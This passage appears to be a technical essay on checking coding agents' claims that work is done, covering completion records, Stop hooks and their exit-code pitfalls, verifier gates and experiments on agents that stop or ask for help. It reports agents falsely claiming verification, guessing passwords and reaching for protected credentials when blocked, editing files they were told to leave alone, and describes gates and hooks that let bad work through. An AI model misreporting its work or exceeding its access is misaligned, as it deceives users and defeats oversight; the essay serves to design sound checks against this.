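Other people can judge a verifier only if they can see how its developers tested it. Ganhotra proposes an audit trail for leaderboards that would also state how much uncertainty remains. Companies' internal benchmarks would need an audit trail too. For instance, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 gave a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" but disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contained or how OpenAI had vetted it.

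Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its audit findings on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro without labels for individual tasks, so nobody else can recalculate a score with the faulty tasks excluded. Releasing the verdict on each control for each task would provide more detail than those labels and would take little extra work once someone has run the controls.

The main argument against full disclosure is that it helps people and models exploit the faults. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their list of defects to inflate scores, but published it so that maintainers could fix the defects.

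## When should an agent be allowed to report that it is done?

An agent can have good reasons to stop before the work is finished, so permission to stop should be separate from permission to claim success. A reasonable rule is that an agent may call its work verified only if a check it couldn't alter ran in full on the version it delivers and passed. Software can enforce most of this rule if it keeps adequate records, but records can't make up for a weak test.

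### A completion record

A *completion record* ties one claim to the evidence for it. For the leap-year repair it might look like this:

```json
{
  "claim": "is_leap_year follows the full calendar rule",
  "code_version": "c3f1",
  "command": "pytest tests/test_leap.py",
  "expected": ["test_1900", "test_2000", "test_2024"],
  "ran": ["test_1900", "test_2000", "test_2024"],
  "result": "3 passed",
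  "exit_status": 0,
  "finished": "2026-12-04T14:07:31Z"
}
```

The code version should be a hash of the files' contents, because a commit ID doesn't cover uncommitted edits. The list of expected tests should be the one from before the agent's first edit, plus any tests the task adds, so that a deleted test shows up as missing.

The agent can write the claim that it is done, but the surrounding software should fill in the rest of the report. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a log that was supposed to record independently which check had decided each result. The software copied that field from the check itself, so a check could have supplied any name.

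Let v be the version tested, d the version delivered, E the set of expected tests and P the set that passed. The agent may report "verified" only if

v = d, E is not empty, and every test in E is also in P.

The table applies this rule to four records, where A is the code before the agent's first edit and B and C are later versions.

| Case | Tested | Delivered | Expected / ran / passed | What the agent may report |
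|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pass | C | C | 3 / 3 / 3 | These three tests verify the claim |
| Pass before the last edit | B | C | 3 / 3 / 3 | An earlier version passed; this one is untested |
| No tests ran | C | C | 3 / 0 / 0 | Not verified |
| One failure | C | C | 3 / 3 / 2 | Not verified; one test fails |

If a passing test result is outdated, the agent should run the test again before reporting that it is done. A rerun would have caught the mistake of the agent that reported production as "deployed and healthy" based on an older version.

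If the agent says that a test failure is pre-existing, it also needs a record of the same command run in the same environment on the original code, from before the whole job and not just the latest step. If the test passes on the original code, the agent's work probably broke it. If it fails there with the same error, the explanation is plausible, and a person can accept that failure by name while the other tests remain compulsory. If it fails with a different error or gives no result, the cause is still unknown.

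Without such records, claims are very hard to check afterwards. In the main experiment of *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents marked their work as verified in 5,674 of the runs considered for an audit. The audit supported 37 of those claims, contradicted 17 and left 5,620 unresolved. The share of contradicted claims could therefore be anywhere from 0.3% to 99.35%.

### Who decides?

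The simplest arrangement is to accept the agent's own report that it is done. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, the documentation for an open-source agent system that DeepSeek published in August 2026 describes completion as the worker's own declaration and leaves an independent evaluator for later. Relying on the agent's report is hard to defend when its self-tests pass almost as often on wrong work as on correct work.

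The surrounding software can compare versions and count tests without any judgement, and the agent's claims can't change the result. In one experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, an agent wrote its file in a private scratch folder and reported "Created and verified". The check looked in the project folder, found nothing changed and rejected the work four times. The researchers nearly published this as a weakness of the agent before they found that they had configured it wrongly. But such software can't determine whether the tests cover what the user wanted.

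A separate model can read the request, but model reviewers in BOBA-Bench were right only 53% of the time, so a reviewer shouldn't be able to overrule a failing test. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that requiring work to pass a model judge as well as a fixed check can't increase the share of wrong work accepted, however bad the judge is, though it can increase the share of correct work rejected.

For example, suppose a check accepts 20% of wrong work and 95% of correct work, and a judge accepts 77% of wrong work and 92% of correct work, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in BOBA-Bench. If their errors are independent, requiring both to approve would accept 15% of wrong work and 87% of correct work. Requiring approval from either one would accept 82% of wrong work.

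Reviewing agents also need their own copy of the project. In an audit of the *Bounded Loops* software, an agent told to change nothing edited three source files while another agent was reading them.

A person still has to decide what the request meant, whether a known failure is acceptable, and whether the agent should have more access. These decisions take time, so it makes sense to use software to answer the mechanical questions first.

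### Stop rules in current coding tools

Several coding tools let users attach a *hook*, which is a script or other check that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work. Anthropic's reference for Claude Code and OpenAI's for Codex both list a Stop hook, which runs when the agent tries to end its turn.

A hook's exit status determines whether the agent can continue or finish. In OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, status 0 lets the agent proceed and status 2 from a Stop hook prevents it from finishing. The OpenHands documentation says this matches Claude Code's behavior. Other failure codes only produce a warning by default. *Hook Stdout Schema Reference*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code, lists them as non-blocking, and *Claude Code Hooks Explained* warns that they include status 1, the usual Unix failure code.

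This is an easy trap, because pytest returns 1 when a test fails. Suppose a user enters `pytest tests` directly as a Stop hook in Claude Code:

| What happened | pytest's exit status | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | 0 | May finish |
| A test failed | 1 | May finish, with a warning |
| Something interrupted the run | 2 | Has to continue |
| The command line was wrong | 4 | May finish, with a warning |
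| pytest collected no tests | 5 | May finish, with a warning |

The hook would let the agent finish after an ordinary test failure and block it only after an interruption. A small wrapper turns every pytest failure into status 2 and sends the output to the error stream, where the agent can read it:

```bash
pytest tests >&2 || exit 2
```

If the script shortens the log with a pipe, it also needs `pipefail`. The wrapper doesn't help if the script is missing or something kills it, since those failures normally produce other exit codes.

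Whether a hook can block an action also depends on when the hook runs. A hook that runs after a tool call can't block that call, and exiting with status 2 only sends the error text back to the agent. Status 0 with no output is ambiguous. For a hook that runs before a tool call, Anthropic explains that it means the hook has no decision to report, not that it approves the call. A Stop hook that exits with 0 after checking nothing therefore has the same effect as one whose tests passed.

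Hooks can also return a written decision. According to the independent guide *Codex CLI Hooks Engine* (2026), when a Stop hook in Codex returns "block", the agent continues with the stated reason added to its prompt. Claude Code can let another model decide. *claude code hooks*, another unofficial reference, has an example in which a second agent must run the unit tests and answer true or false. The default time limit is 60 seconds, which many test suites would exceed.

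A strict Stop hook can keep an agent working forever on a failure it can't repair. An older version of Anthropic's page advises scripts to check `stop_hook_active`, a field that shows whether a Stop hook has already made the agent continue. But a script that always allows the second attempt to stop will block a failure only once. It would be safer to let the agent stop after the hook has blocked it a few times and have the software label the result "not verified".

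### The rule in *Bounded Loops*

Bhardwaj and colleagues built a system that separates these outcomes. An agent works on a task, and a *gate*, their name for the verifier, decides whether it is done. Each attempt follows the same steps:

1. The agent edits the files it is allowed to change.
2. The software looks for changes to protected files, including the gate's own code, and ends the run if it finds any.
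3. The gate examines the work without seeing the agent's account of it.
4. The software adds the verdict to a log.
5. A pass ends the task as "done", and a rejection leads to another attempt until a limit on attempts or lack of progress halts the run. If the gate couldn't reach an opinion, the run ends as an error.

For a job made of several tasks, they prove that

job is done ⇒ the log contains a pass for every task.

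Only one line of the procedure can return "done", and it runs only after a pass that the software has already logged. The agent's own claim is not one of the conditions. Each log entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so an outsider can detect most later edits. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can still forge it, unless a copy of the final hash exists elsewhere.

The theorem doesn't prove that the work is correct, or that every pass applies to the final files. Within one task, the gate runs straight after the agent's last edit, so the pass is current. But if several tasks share files, a later task could change work that had already passed an earlier gate, and the theorem would still hold. A completion record with a hash of the tested files would make that change detectable.

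The proof also assumes that the gate always finishes, does not rely on the agent's account, and is out of the agent's reach. The gate may return no verdict only if someone called it incorrectly or one of its own protected files is missing or unreadable. Empty or malformed work must get a verdict, because producing the work was the agent's job. Before the researchers adopted this rule, 24 of their checkers reported such cases as "could not run", so the measured error rate left out 84 of 233 test cases and looked perfect.

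A gate can meet all these conditions and still be useless. One gate required that debits equal credits in a set of accounts and that every transaction have a category. An agent could pass it by deleting all the transactions.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often gates accept bad work by damaging work that the gates had already accepted. This exposed 47 defects in the gates. After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged versions. The researchers then tried a new kind of damage, which removed the content but kept the structure, leaving, for example, a contract with all its headings and no text. The same gates accepted 14 of 60 of these versions, or 23%. The earlier result of zero had mostly shown that the gates could catch the faults that had guided their repair. These rates are for the researchers' own gates and may not apply to others.

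### Four guards that could not report a failure

The audit of the *Bounded Loops* software also found four checks that could not do their job:

- A release test saved its subject's exit status but never read it. The test looked only for unexpected items in the output, so a program that crashed and printed nothing passed.
- A build pipeline ran its tests before its type checker, and a failure in the tests ended the job. The type checker had never run, and type errors had built up behind it.
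- A test was supposed to confirm that the software noticed a changed file, but it used the one filename that the software deliberately ignores. It failed every time, and people had stopped reading it.
- A test always demanded exit status 0, even on a platform where the software was right to refuse. It passed on the developers' machines and could never pass on the build server.

Two of these didn't produce false passes. A check that always fails is uninformative too, because nobody can tell when something new has broken.

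A completion gate needs its own negative controls, which are cases it should reject. The developers took twelve recent repairs, undid each one and ran the tests again. The tests caught eleven of the reversals but missed one, where the repair had changed two places in the code and no test covered the second. Another reversal made the program loop forever, so such checks need a time limit and a separate label for runs that time out.

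### *Knowing When to Stop*

A gate can block a false claim, but an agent that can't finish still needs an acceptable way to stop. Chen and colleagues took repair tasks that agents could solve and introduced obstacles, such as making the source folder read-only. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents gathered enough evidence to recognise that they needed help in 98.6% of runs, after about eight steps on average. A third of the runs still continued to the limit of 80 steps, and in some the agent guessed passwords or tried to read protected credentials.

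The agents could already end a run honestly by marking their work as unverified. Giving them a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions to use it, cut the share of runs that reached the limit from 34.0% to 6.7% across eight models. But in 10 of the 816 runs where the obstacle was temporary, the agent handed over an empty patch although trying again would have worked.

Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the handover tool, so the researchers added a monitor for that model alone. The monitor looked for related evidence, such as a refused edit and a refused permission change on the same file. It then reminded the agent of this evidence and offered a partly completed request for help. The experiment used 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with five obstacles, for 510 runs with the reminders and 510 without. The agent had the handover tool in both groups. If it asked for help,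 a script removed the obstacle once and let it continue.

With the reminders, the share of tasks eventually repaired rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The effect on unsupported claims of verification was much less clear. A claim counted as supported only if a relevant check had run on the delivered files after the last source change. The third row of the table comes from subtracting the first from the last.

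| | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims before any help | 13 of 510 | 5 of 510 |
| Runs that continued after help | 83 | 217 |
| Unsupported claims in those continued runs | 9 | 27 |
| Unsupported claims over complete runs | 22 of 510 | 32 of 510 |

The rate fell early on partly because more agents asked for help instead of claiming to be done. Among runs where the agent didn't ask for help, it fell from 3.0% to 1.7%. After help, the rate was nearly the same in both groups (11% and 12%), so the later rise seems to come from the larger number of continued runs.

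Both differences are weak evidence. The p-values were 0.035 for the fall and 0.156 for the rise, with no correction for the number of comparisons, so the rise could easily be chance. A single AI assistant judged the claims and could see the overall results. The reminders helped this model finish blocked work, but the experiment doesn't show that they made its final reports more reliable.

### Tested measures and their costs

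Only some of these measures have experimental support.

| Measure | Evidence | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for handing work to a person | Far fewer runs reached the step limit, across eight models | Some agents gave up on temporary faults |
| Reminders about an obstacle | One model repaired more tasks after outside help | 217 interventions instead of 83 |
| A message that an outside check failed | Agents completed more chains in BOBA-Bench | Some repairs broke working code |
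| A gate that the agent can't alter | A proof about the log, and tests by the system's own developers | Time to run the gate and effort to test it |
| Completion records, rerunning tests after the last edit, and checking failures on the starting code | Sensible, but apparently no controlled experiment | Extra test runs and storage |
| Stop hooks that block on failure | Documented behaviour, but no measured effect on false reports | Repeated attempts when the check is wrong |

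Checking can add a lot of time. *Bounded Loops* never cuts a gate short, because an unfinished check gives no verdict. In its standard settings, one gate may take as long as the agent's entire time allowance, so a run can last up to twice the stated limit.

People may have limited time to review rejected work. Suppose agents finish 200 tasks a day, 180 of them correctly, and the check they must pass before reporting success accepts 95% of correct work and 20% of wrong work. It rejects 25 tasks a day, 9 of which are correct. If a person spends ten minutes on each rejection, the reviews take just over four hours a day, and four wrong results are still reported as successes.

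Better handover notes could shorten that work. Chen and colleagues had a model rate 3,149 requests for help. Nearly all included the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% were incomplete on what the agent had finished, what remained and what it had verified. Software that keeps completion records could automatically fill in much of the missing information about what was verified.
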